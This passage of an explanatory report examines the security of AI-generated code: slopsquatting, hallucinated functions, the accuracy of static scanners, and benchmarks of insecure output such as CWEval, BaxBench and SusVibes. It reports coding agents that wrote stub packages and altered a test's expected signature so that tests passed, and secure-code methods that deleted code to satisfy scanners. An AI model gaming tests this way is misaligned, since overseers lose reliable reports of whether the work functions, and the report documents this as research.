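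Koi published no model output to support this, and some of the names have a simpler explanation. The real package is an add-on for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, and ESLint's settings files let programmers leave out the prefix `eslint-plugin-`. A person who copied the short name from a settings file would make the same mistake without AI. Durnas, whose employer Aikido sells protection against such packages, thinks slopsquatting is already happening but concedes that nobody can prove why the attackers chose the names.

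The label "slopsquatting" fits a campaign from August 2026 even less well. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* uses the term in its headline, but says only that the package names appear to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* found that many of the names combined a few recurring terms, such as `bigops` and `bnpl`, with other words. Such names look more like the output of a script than names collected from models.

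Churilov's data provide the most direct evidence because they start from names that models had written. Within about six months, 25 of these 2,282 names became registered packages, and one of those packages carried malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries had since removed. Even so, the attackers may have picked the names for reasons unrelated to the models.

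The study also tested whether publishing invented names attracts attackers, because a list of names that the models had all invented went online by mistake in April 2026 and stayed there for six months. About 1% of the published names were registered, the same share as for the unpublished ones. But the groups were small, so the comparison could have reliably detected only a rise to roughly 10% or more.

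Other versions of the attack exist only as demonstrations. Models also invent names for *skills*, which are sets of instructions that users install to teach an agent a task. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code had repeatedly invented, and Claude Code then recommended it. In a controlled test, *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) used invented skill names to run its own code through three commercial assistants.

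### Loud errors and silent ones

Without an attacker, an invented name usually does little harm because the program stops. Suppose that a model tries to repair `read_upload`, the function that attackers can use to fetch files from outside the upload folder, by changing one line:

```python
path = os.path.safe_join(UPLOADS, name)
```

Python's `os.path` has no function called `safe_join`. The first test that requests a file therefore fails with an error message that includes the missing function's name, and the server sends no file. Here the hallucinated call is a safer mistake than the original line, which calls the real function `os.path.join` and causes no error.

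The developers of the web framework Flask removed its function `safe_join` in version 2.1. Code that imports it from Flask works with version 2.0 and fails with 2.1, so an evaluator has to look up each function in the version of the library that the program will use. The function's name alone may not be enough to tell whether it exists. In `x.append(row)`, the function `append` exists if `x` is an ordinary Python list, but not if it is a table from a recent version of the data library pandas, so the checking tool has to work out what `x` is or run the code.

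An invented parameter may not cause an error. Python normally rejects a parameter that a function does not define, but in JavaScript, programmers often pass a function a collection of named options, and many functions ignore any option they do not recognise. For example, the built-in function `fetch`, which requests data over the web, has no `timeout` option, although a similar function in an older version of a popular package did. A program that calls `fetch(url, {timeout: 5000})` runs normally, and its author may believe that it will stop waiting after five seconds, when it can wait much longer if a server never answers.

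A function can also keep its name but change its behaviour. In Python 2, `round(2.5)` gave 3, but in Python 3 it gives 2. Code that relies on the Python 2 result still runs in Python 3 without raising an error, and checking that `round` exists does not reveal the problem.

Some researchers use "hallucination" for a much wider range of errors. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) sorted hallucinations in generated code by hand and found that conflicts with the user's requirements were especially common. A program with such a conflict can call only packages and functions that exist, and it will often run without an error.

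Running code exposes many missing packages that static checks, which only read the code, do not detect. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites an experiment in which 90% of projects passed a static check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the packages were loaded.

An agent that runs the code can also hide the error. Matter gave agents projects that required a package they had no legitimate way to get, such as one on a private server for which they had no password. The agents usually wrote a *stub*, a stand-in with the right name and none of the real functions, and the tests then passed. In one project, the agent lacked a secret key for checking signatures, so it made up a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected signature in the test to match.

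The agent system SetupX used stand-ins in all 16 runs without a rule against them, and in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt forbade them and told the agent to report the problem. Matter had more success with a simpler agent that had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report. That agent used no stand-ins in 16 runs, although with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

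## Looking for insecure code with scanners

The function `read_upload` has a path traversal flaw, but it calls only functions that exist and passes its functional tests. *Static analysis* tools, which programmers often call scanners, search source code for such flaws without running it. A scan needs no test inputs or working server and usually takes seconds, which is why many published figures on insecure generated code come from scanners.

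### Following a file name to the disk

A scanner first parses the source code into a tree. A function might contain an assignment, which contains a call, which contains its inputs. The scanner then applies rules, most of which carry a CWE number. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three common tools. Bandit, which works only on Python, runs a set of security checks over the tree. Semgrep compares the code with patterns that look much like source code. CodeQL stores the program in a database and can follow data from one function to another.

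The simplest rules only look for calls to functions that are rarely safe. Python's `eval`, for example, runs text as code. If a calculator passes whatever the user types to `eval`, the user can type a command that deletes files.

`read_upload` contains nothing so conspicuous. It calls `open`, but so does nearly every Python program that reads a file, and a rule that flagged them all would be useless. The scanner has to work out whether the path could come from somebody untrusted, which is the job of *taint analysis*. A taint rule lists *sources*, where untrusted data enters the program, and *sinks*, where such data could do harm. It also lists checks that make the data safe. Suppose a website uses the function like this:

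```python
@app.route("/download")
def download():
    return read_upload(request.args["name"])
```

In outline, a taint analyser would proceed as follows:

1. The value `request.args["name"]` comes from the web address that the visitor requested. It is a source, so the analyser marks the value as untrusted.
2. The value enters `read_upload` as `name`, which gets the same mark.
3. `os.path.join` combines `name` with the folder, so the mark passes to `path`.
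4. `path` reaches `open`, a sink for path traversal. No recognised check lies in between, so the analyser reports CWE-22 at that line.

Without `download`, the analyser may find nothing to report, because `name` could instead come from the programmer's list of files. A model asked for one function usually returns only that function, so an evaluator who scans the answer alone can get a clean result for code that the analyser would flag in a complete website.

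### A check that is missing

With `eval`, the flaw is something in the code. With `read_upload`, the flaw is something that the code lacks, and the repaired version still opens a file whose name came from a visitor:

```python
def read_upload(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(UPLOADS, name))
    if not path.startswith(UPLOADS + "/"):
        return None
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
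        return f.read()
```

`os.path.realpath` works out which file the path leads to, and the next line rejects anything outside the folder. To tell the two versions apart, a scanner has to detect that this `if` makes the later call safe. If the programmer moves the check into a separate function such as `inside_uploads`, a scanner that doesn't treat that function as a check will still raise a false alarm. But a scanner that accepts any deletion of `../` as a check will pass the faulty repair, which an attacker can defeat with `.../...//`. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixed lists of sources and sinks caused both false alarms and missed flaws, even in a mature taint analyser.

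Some missing checks cannot be detected from the code alone. Suppose that only the customer who owns an uploaded file may download it. A download function that does not enforce this rule looks exactly like a correct function for a site where all files are public. The difference is in the specification, which the scanner does not have. This weakness is CWE-862, missing authorization, which Lunghi and colleagues include among the flaws that pattern rules cannot detect.

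Scanners also cover some weaknesses much better than others. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 analysers from the research literature. Together, the tools could detect 161 of the weakness types in the CWE catalogue, but most concentrated on a few well-known ones, such as memory errors and *injection*, in which untrusted text runs as a command. The flaws the tools found were rarely exploitable.

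### From Copilot to Veracode

Insecure generated code became a research topic in 2021, when *Asleep at the Keyboard?* reported that about 40% of the programs it tested from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios designed around well-known weaknesses. They checked most of the 1,689 resulting programs with CodeQL and the rest by hand. Because they had picked situations in which a programmer could easily go wrong, the 40% is not an estimate for Copilot's code in general, though people have often quoted it as one.

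Meta's CyberSecEval followed in 2023, with tasks in several programming languages and scanner rules to score the answers. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) points out that the benchmark's reference solutions are fragments of functions rather than complete programs, which makes functional tests hard to write. A scanner can report that an answer contains no insecure pattern, but it can't show whether the answer works.

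The best-known current figures come from Veracode, a company that sells scanners and related security tools. Its tasks also invite mistakes. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), there are 80 of them, and each can be solved in a secure or an insecure way. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, lists the four kinds of flaw in the latest edition:

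- SQL injection, in which a user's input changes a command to a database
- cross-site scripting, in which one visitor's input runs as code in another visitor's browser
- log injection, in which input forges entries in a program's records
- weak cryptography

The prompts do not mention security.

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reported an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, about the same as a year earlier. Nearly all of the programs were valid code. Among the newest models, GPT-5.5 did best with 68% and Qwen3.7-max did worst with 50%. Pass rates ranged from 63% for Python to 30% for Java. Models built for coding did no better than general ones. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others.

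By October the average had risen to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73%. Veracode (2026) called this the first meaningful gain since it began measuring, and a record above the previous high of 68%. But Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025, so the best score rose by one percentage point in a year, which is less than one task in 80. The two averages also cover different sets of models.

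The gain was also uneven. Between July and October, the pass rate rose from 87% to 87.4% for weak cryptography, from 83% to 83.7% for SQL injection, and from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting. By elimination, most of the improvement must have come from log injection. The low rate for cross-site scripting is probably another case of the missing check. A safe database query has a standard form that a model can copy, but to prevent cross-site scripting, the program has to treat a visitor's text differently depending on where it will appear on the page.

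Veracode has a commercial interest in reporting insecure code, since three of the four recommendations to companies in its July release are to use kinds of tool it sells. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the company did publish the improvement in October. The greater risk is that readers take the 44% failure rate as the share of all generated code that is insecure, when it covers only tasks with a known trap, done by models without a warning, a coding agent's tools or a human reviewer. The July release also doesn't estimate how often Veracode's own check misses a flaw or raises a false alarm.

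### How often scanners are right

Two measures describe a scanner's mistakes. *Recall* is the share of insecure programs that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged programs that are insecure. To calculate either, somebody has to find out which programs are insecure without relying on the scanner.

Dai and colleagues manually checked a small sample of programs written by the model Mistral 7B for vulnerabilities. They judged 21 of the programs vulnerable and 21 safe, and compared these judgements with the results of the scanners CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer.

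| Scanner | Vulnerable programs flagged | Safe programs flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 10% | 100% |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 14% | 60% |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 43% | 60% |

CodeQL raised no false alarms but missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. The sample is tiny, and some of the judgements may be too strict. Elsewhere in the study, for example, Dai and colleagues say CodeQL overlooked a flaw in a program that runs a shell script without checking it for malicious commands. But the task was to run the user's backup script, so any correct program has to run it.

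The three scanners also give very different results on the same code. On one large set of programs written by the model Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeQL passed 98.8%, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. Most earlier research on making generated code safer had relied on CodeQL alone, the most lenient of the three.

Lunghi and colleagues measured recall on more programs, using SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with functional tests and security tests. The security tests run each program on an input built to trigger a weakness. Depending on the model, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one security test. Bandit and Semgrep together flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs.

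Precision on the same tasks was 75% to 83%, but that has to be judged against the share of all working programs that were insecure. For Qwen2.5-72B, 80.0% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 81.1% of all working programs, so picking programs at random would have done as well. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a flag raised the chance that a program was insecure from 62% to 75%, but the scanners flagged only about 12 of its 347 working programs. Of the unflagged programs, 61.5% were insecure, about half a percentage point less than the share for all its working programs.

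The RiskyPy benchmark has the opposite problem. Alerts are common because it includes only tasks for which a scanner had flagged a model's solution. The scanners caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but they did so by flagging 76% to 90% of all working programs. Precision was 48% to 61%, barely above the share of all programs that were insecure. These figures are less reliable than those for SecEvalPlus because a language model decided which programs were insecure. When two experienced engineers independently labelled 50 of the programs, they agreed on only 33.

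Many false alarms occur because a rule flags a pattern even when the task calls for it. BaxBench, a benchmark of web server programs, requires each server to accept connections from other machines, and one of Semgrep's rules flags this setting. The rule makes sense for a programmer who is testing a program on a laptop and doesn't want strangers to connect. It was the most frequent alert on BaxBench. Of the flagged servers that DeepSeek wrote, 38.6% were exploitable, compared with 41.0% of all its working servers.

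These results apply to Bandit and Semgrep. Lunghi and colleagues left out CodeQL because it was too slow for another part of their experiment, and they acknowledge that better data tracking could change the results. However, CodeQL had two hits out of 21 in the hand check, which is not encouraging.

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tested code that scanners had not flagged. Bandit and Semgrep found nothing in 654 of 1,355 Python files. AI agents then looked for flaws in those 654 files, tried to exploit what they found, and succeeded with 83 of them (12.7%). Most of the successes came from RedCode, a collection built around dangerous behaviour, so this is not a rate for ordinary code. The same model proposed the flaws and judged the attacks, so it could have confirmed its own mistakes. But the agents may also have missed some flaws, because they attacked only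 the 235 files that the model already suspected.

Neither scanner raised an alert anywhere in the collection for several weaknesses that the agents later exploited, including missing authorization, passwords stored in a form that is too easy to crack, and random numbers that an attacker can predict. Running the same scanners again would not help, because their rules do not cover these weaknesses.

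### Secure because it does nothing

The safest version of `read_upload`, by a scanner's count, is this one:

```python
def read_upload(name):
    pass
```

A Python function containing only `pass` does nothing. It opens no files, so an attacker can't use it to read one, and a scanner finds nothing to flag. Dai and colleagues found a real case. They asked a model to write a function that creates files containing random numbers, and it produced working code with a path traversal flaw. They then added CodeGuard+, a method that steers a model towards safer code while it writes. This time the model wrote only the import lines and the function's first line. Studies usually measured security with a scanner and tested functionality on a separate set of tasks, and any study that did so would have counted this answer as a success.

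Dai and colleagues instead checked the same programs for both security and functionality, testing CodeGuard+ and three other methods for generating secure code. SVEN and SafeCoder train a model on secure and insecure examples, while PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no flaws. PromSec turned 43% of the working but insecure programs written by the model DeepSeek-Coder into programs that no scanner flagged but that no longer worked. The researchers read all 63 of these and found that PromSec had deleted the insecure code instead of fixing it in 58. SVEN did the same in 52 of 69 cases.

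PromSec, a method for making generated code safer, raised the share of GPT-3.5's programs that passed Bandit's checks from 75% to 85%. But the share that passed all their functional tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that passed both the tests and all three scanners fell from 32% to 24%.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) audited three of these methods on Python tasks with tests for both functionality and security. The percentages are shares of all the outputs each method should have produced.

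| Method | CodeQL found no flaw | Program did not run correctly | Passed the functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

The middle column counts broken programs among all outputs, including those that CodeQL flagged, so it does not quite match Tessa and colleagues' summary that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs were non-functional. Still, many outputs must have been both broken and rated secure. CodeQL flagged only 1.5% of PromSec's outputs, so even if all of those were broken, at least 58% of PromSec's outputs were both. The same subtraction gives at least 33% for SVEN and 28% for SafeCoder.

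In a separate count, the audit accepted a program only if it passed the tests and satisfied CodeQL, Bandit and a model acting as judge. The acceptance rates were 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. These are higher than the rates for the tests alone, which is impossible if both counts cover the same programs, because an extra requirement can only remove programs. At least one of the counts must therefore contain an error or use a different definition. Both sets of rates are far below CodeQL's figures. None of these rates describes current models, because the underlying models, which include CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, are several years old. However, any model can get a good scanner score by leaving code out.

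The problem is worse when researchers use the same scanner to guide repairs and to evaluate them. PromSec's developers had it repair programs until Bandit found no more flaws, then used Bandit as one measure of the result. When Tessa and colleagues scattered 200 lines of useless code through the programs to be repaired, PromSec's Bandit score rose from 88% to 98%. They suspect that the useless code triggered extra rounds of repair, each of which fitted the programs more closely to Bandit's rules.

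Lunghi and colleagues tested this effect on RiskyPy with three models and four ways of passing a scanner's alerts to a model, which made 12 comparisons. The share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12, but when the independent judge assessed security instead, only 2 showed a significant gain.

### What scanners remain good for

Scanners are very fast. In the study by Pourleyli and colleagues, scanning all 1,355 files took 77 seconds, while the agents' search for flaws and their attacks took 28.7 hours. A team can therefore scan every change to its code. Each alert also comes with a line number and a CWE number. For `read_upload`, an alert for CWE-22 at the call to `open` would direct a reviewer to the right line, and a tester would know to try a name with `../` in it.

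Alerts are most useful when the repair is local. Python's standard tools for reading XML, a common data format, are vulnerable to certain attacks, and the `defusedxml` package offers safer replacements. Lunghi and colleagues interrupted models as they wrote code, showed them the alert and had them continue from before the flagged line. With the XML rule, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash ended up with a secure, working program in 30 of 99 cases and broke a working one in 2. It also handled alerts about `eval` well, though the repair there usually means restructuring the code. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 2 of 63 `eval` cases and broke 23.

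Across all the RiskyPy tasks, the scanner's alerts raised DeepSeek's share of secure, working programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. But asking the model to criticise and revise its own code without the scanner achieved 63.5%. The scanner's main advantage was that it required only about a tenth as much generated text as self-criticism.

False alarms do more damage when a model receives them than when a developer does. Developers tend to ignore alerts they consider pointless, so the program keeps working. On BaxBench, Lunghi and colleagues told the models to put the task's requirements ahead of the scanner's advice, but the models still removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, and no other machine could then reach the server. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such alerts before a model receives them, which requires someone to compare the scanner's rules with the specification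 first.

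## Looking for insecure code by attacking it

A scanner's alert is a guess that an attack would work. In a *security test*, evaluators try the attack and check whether the harm occurs. For example, they might call `read_upload` with the path `../settings.env`.

More functional tests would not do the same job, even in enormous numbers. An attacker would try the name `/etc/passwd` first. Suppose testers instead sent `read_upload` random 11-character names made up of letters, digits, dots and slashes. There are 64 such characters, so the chance that a name is `/etc/passwd` is 1 in 64¹¹, or about 1 in 74 billion billion. At a billion names a second, the testers would need more than 2,000 years on average to hit it.

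Most websites can tolerate an ordinary bug that affects one request in a billion, because users rarely trigger it. A vulnerability that rare can be as bad as one that affects half of all requests, because an attacker sends the request that triggers it every time. Evaluators therefore can't judge a program's security by its average performance.

### One function, two tests

Here are a functional test and a security test for `read_upload`:

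```python
from pathlib import Path

def test_functional():
    Path(UPLOADS, "report.pdf").write_bytes(b"figures")
    assert read_upload("report.pdf") == b"figures"

def test_security():
    Path(UPLOADS, "../secret.txt").write_bytes(b"canary-7f3a")
    try:
        result = read_upload("../secret.txt")
    except Exception:
        result = None
    assert result != b"canary-7f3a"
```

The functional test puts a report in the upload folder and checks that the program returns its contents. The security test uses the method of Akhoundali and colleagues. It plants a secret file outside the folder, and the program fails if it returns the secret text. The program may refuse by returning `None`, stopping with an error, or in any other way.

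Four versions of the function from earlier sections would do as follows:

| Version of `read_upload` | Functional test | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | passes | fails |
| Checks where the full path leads | passes | passes |
| Contains only `pass` | fails | passes |
| Deletes every `../` in one pass | passes | passes |

A program that does nothing can pass a security test, so evaluators count only programs that pass both the security test and a test of whether they work. A program that deletes `../` from file paths can pass both and still be vulnerable to `.../...//secret.txt`, or simply to `/etc/passwd`.

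### Scores that count both tests

*CWEval* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which every task has tests of both kinds, along with two scores. Func@k is ordinary pass@k, calculated from the functional tests. *Func-sec@k* is the estimated chance that at least one of k programs passes both the functional and the security tests. Suppose a model writes n programs for a task, of which p pass the functional tests and b pass both. Func-sec@k then uses the pass@k formula, with b as the number of successes:

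func-sec@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n−b, k) / C(n, k)

The *functionality-security gap* is func@k minus func-sec@k. The *conditional vulnerability rate* is (p − b) / p, the share of working programs that fail a security test.

In the earlier pass@k example, a model wrote ten programs for one task, and three worked. Suppose one of those three is also secure.

| Programs drawn (k) | func@k | func-sec@k | Gap |
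|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

For k = 5, 126 of the 252 possible selections contain no program that both works and is secure. The conditional vulnerability rate is two thirds for any k.

The gap grows at first because a few extra attempts are likely to include a working program but not the only secure one. It disappears when all ten programs are included, although the model is no safer. A user who has all ten still has to find the secure program among the three that work, and functional tests can't distinguish it from the other two. For a user who accepts the first answer, the relevant gap is the one at k = 1, which is the share of all answers that work but are insecure.

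### Thirty-two models on the same 119 tasks

The largest study of the gap, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026), used CWEval to compare 32 models from seven companies: Google, OpenAI and five Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. It tested three successive versions from each company and, where one existed, a smaller and cheaper variant.

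CWEval has 119 tasks covering 31 CWE weakness types in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The model completes a partial source file that contains the function's first line, a comment describing what the function should do, and the packages it may use. The descriptions involve a risky operation but do not mention security. Each task comes with two human-approved solutions, one that passes only the functional tests and one that also passes the security tests, which shows that the security tests can distinguish the two. The researchers tested 100 programs per task from each model, for a total of 380,800.

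Each company's newest flagship model wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than its oldest did. But at k = 1, the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure still ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini, this means 28 of every 100 programs worked but failed the attack.

The gap between func@1 and func-sec@1 for Google's models had barely moved since Gemini 1.5 Pro, when it was about 0.31. But func@1 rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and func-sec@1 rose by slightly more, from about 0.38 to 0.66. The newer model therefore produces many more secure programs, and the share of working programs that are insecure fell from roughly 45% to 30%. The gap is easy to misread on its own, so it is sensible that Santos de Moura and colleagues report it with both scores.

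OpenAI narrowed the gap the most, from about 0.30 with GPT-4o to about 0.10 with GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol did not narrow it further.

Cheaper models were sometimes worse. Of 22 comparisons between a flagship and its smaller sibling, at either one attempt or fifty, nine showed a statistically significant difference, and the smaller model had the wider gap in eight of those. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote working programs almost as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro but fewer secure ones, so a developer who compared only functional scores would see little reason to pay for the larger model.

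Asking a model to write `read_upload` would still be risky. On the path traversal tasks, at least half of the working programs were insecure for every company's newest models except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Forged log entries and returning mistakes

Nearly all of the models failed on *log injection*, CWE-117. Programs keep logs of what has happened, usually one entry per line, and the models' Python programs typically built an entry like this:

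```python
entry = f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

If a visitor's message contains a line break followed by `[09:00] Received: admin logged out`, the log gains a second entry that looks as real as the first. An intruder can use such entries to mislead whoever investigates later. Removing line breaks from the message is enough to prevent this. The same omission in the header lines that a web server sends before a page causes HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), and most models failed on that too. GPT-5 did best among the flagship models, with more than half of its working programs secure, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain.

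Nearly every model fails the log injection test, so the test itself may be flawed. Some programs log multi-line messages on purpose, and the task descriptions don't mention line breaks. But the attack is real, and a careful programmer would know about it. Veracode's October scores, which come from different tasks and include newer models, suggest that models have recently started to get better at preventing log injection.

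Newer models also made mistakes that older ones had avoided. In one group of tasks, the code has to search a text for a pattern that the user supplies. Earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. The same companies' newest flagship models treat the pattern as a *regular expression*, a more flexible kind of pattern written in a small language for describing text. But some regular expressions take extremely long to evaluate. In Python, searching for `(a+)+$` in a row of a's that ends with an exclamation mark takes roughly twice as long for each additional a, so a visitor who supplies both the pattern and the text can tie up the server with a few dozen characters.

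Some newer models also made more memory and arithmetic errors than older ones. GPT-4o's code had no out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of its data, but code from OpenAI's newest models had some. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any of the newest models. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 worst weakness types. Several of these types were tested with only one or two tasks, so a single result may reflect a quirk of a task. Still, a team that upgrades its model should rerun its security tests instead of assuming that the new version is at least as safe on every weakness.

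### When the library makes the decision

The same models, asked for the same kind of function, wrote insecure code far more often in some languages than in others. Many websites identify a logged-in user by a *signed token*, a piece of text with a signature that only the server's secret key can produce. The server should check the signature using the one algorithm it expects. Among working programs, 73% in Go and 71% in C failed the security test for this, compared with 4% in Python.

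The Python library refuses to read a token unless the programmer states the permitted algorithm, so nearly every Python program included `algorithms=["HS256"]`. The models did not need to know more about security in Python to get this right. The insecure programs in the other languages checked the signature with the key but accepted any algorithm of the same general type. This flaw is probably mild because an attacker would still need the key, so a failed security test does not always mean that a program is easy to break into.

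Python did worse than JavaScript with YAML, a common format for settings files. The task supplied an unsafe loader, which can run code hidden in a file, and 80% of the working Python programs were insecure. The roughly one in five that called `safe_load` instead were all secure. JavaScript's loader is safe by default, and none of the working JavaScript programs were insecure.

Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models take the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers. If that is right, a company can make generated code a good deal safer without changing the model, by giving it safe functions to call. For example, a model asked to write `read_upload` would be more likely to write it safely in a project that already had a checked `open_upload` function than in an empty file.

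### Smarter, but not safer?

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026) had earlier reached a gloomier conclusion using the same benchmark in *Smarter, but Not Safer*. They introduced the gap as a measure and tracked it across four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama, with ten programs per task. They reported that functional scores had levelled off above 90% while security improved more slowly. The gap narrowed slightly for GPT and Claude but not significantly for Llama, the only family whose models are free to download. They also found the failures on log injection and the new memory errors in the most advanced models.

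Their title overstates their results. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, the gap at k = 1 for GPT fell by more than half in the earlier study, from 0.360 to 0.144. Cannavale and colleagues based their main conclusion on k = 10, where several attempts can hide how often a single answer is insecure.

Their other conclusion, that downloadable models had stagnated, depended entirely on Llama. They also lacked the computing power to test the largest Llama 4 model, so the series ended with the smaller Scout. Whether outsiders can download a model is a poor guide to how secure its code is. In the larger study, all five families of downloadable models narrowed their gaps significantly for at least one value of k, while Google's closed model did not at k = 1.

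Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, ran CWEval on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with a plain prompt that did not mention security. The model's programs worked 84.7% of the time and passed both the functional and security tests 81.2% of the time. The 3.5-percentage-point gap means that only about 4% of the working programs were insecure, far below anything in the 32-model study.

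Some of the improvement could come from memorization, because CWEval has been public since January 2025 and its secure solutions may be in newer models' training data. Memorization could explain part of a near-perfect score, but not why models kept failing on log injection. Models do worse on harder and newer tasks.

### Attacking whole servers

A single function has few places where a flaw can occur. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models on writing complete *backends*, the parts of web applications that run on the server, store data and answer requests. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 software frameworks, which span six languages. For each task, the model receives a formal list of the requests that the server must handle.

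Evaluators start the finished server and send it ordinary requests to see whether it works. Then they run attacks written by security experts. Some attacks send malicious requests, such as a path with `../` or a database command hidden in a form field. Others check the server's stored data for problems such as unencrypted user passwords.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 was the best model at writing working servers, succeeding on 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks broke into around half of each model's working servers. The project's website also gives a figure of 62%, but this is the share of the best model's servers that were either broken or vulnerable. The other 38% were neither. The site's ranking has separate columns for the share of all servers that work, the share of all servers that work and resist the attacks, and the conditional vulnerability rate, which is the share of working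 servers that do not resist the attacks.

Newer models have not escaped the problem, as the 41% of DeepSeek's working servers that were exploitable in the earlier scanner experiments shows.

### Agents and the mistakes of their predecessors

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents on changes to large existing projects. "Vibe coding" means describing the software one wants and accepting what an agent writes with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 feature requests. In each case a human programmer once built the feature with a vulnerability that somebody later repaired. The researchers made each task as follows:

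1. They found a change that repaired a vulnerability and added tests for it. The added tests became the security tests.
2. They went back to the version just before the repair, in which the feature worked but was vulnerable. The tests for the feature in that version became the functional tests.
3. An AI agent deleted the feature from the project, and another wrote a request for it that did not mention security.
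4. They ran the tests on three versions of the project. The one without the feature had to fail both sets, the vulnerable one had to pass only the functional tests, and the repaired one had to pass both.

People also read every security test and rewrote those that only the original programmer's fix could pass. A typical solution is 175 lines long, in a project of 236,000 lines.

The agent that wrote the most working solutions was SWE-agent, a freely available scaffold, running the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4. Of its 186 solutions, about 106 (57.0%) passed the functional tests, and 22 of those (11.8% of the total) also passed the security tests. The other 84, or 79% of the working solutions, contained the old vulnerability or something close enough to it to fail the security tests.

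One of the 84 involves Django's function for checking a password. When a stored password is unusable, the secure version still runs a check so that the reply takes the usual amount of time. The agent's version returned "no" immediately. That answer was right, so a functional test that compares answers cannot detect the flaw. But an attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist, and then target those people with password guessing or fraudulent emails.

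These results do not show that agents are less careful than people, because the selection includes only features that a person had got wrong, which makes the human success rate on the first attempt zero by construction. For the same reason, the 79% figure does not apply to ordinary features, most of which give less opportunity for a vulnerability. To compare people with agents fairly, Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *SecureVibeBench*, built 105 tasks in C and C++ from the moments when people had introduced real vulnerabilities. But their selection also begins with human failures, so it cannot show whether people or agents make more mistakes in general.

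### Ten percent of what?

The 11.8% is a share of all 186 tasks, including those where the agent's code did not work, but many readers take it for a share of the working solutions. Hyrax (2026) cites figures of 61% and 10.5% from a study at Carnegie Mellon, where SusVibes originated, and writes that only 10.5% of the working implementations were secure. That would make about nine in ten of them vulnerable, but Hyrax's next sentence gives the correct proportion, about eight in ten.

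The security company Endor Labs maintains a public ranking based on an extended version of SusVibes, with 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. The table shows some of the ranking's 2026 results beside the best functional result from the original study. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Worked (all tasks) | Worked and secure (all tasks) | Insecure (working solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
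| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 (original study) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 68% |

Cursor is a program for writing code with a built-in AI agent. In the spring of 2026, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 solved far more tasks than the agent in the original study but did worse on security. In June, Cursor with GPT-5.5 led the ranking, as Hyrax reported. Fable 5 had a lower joint score, mainly because fewer of its solutions worked, but a slightly smaller share of those that did were insecure.

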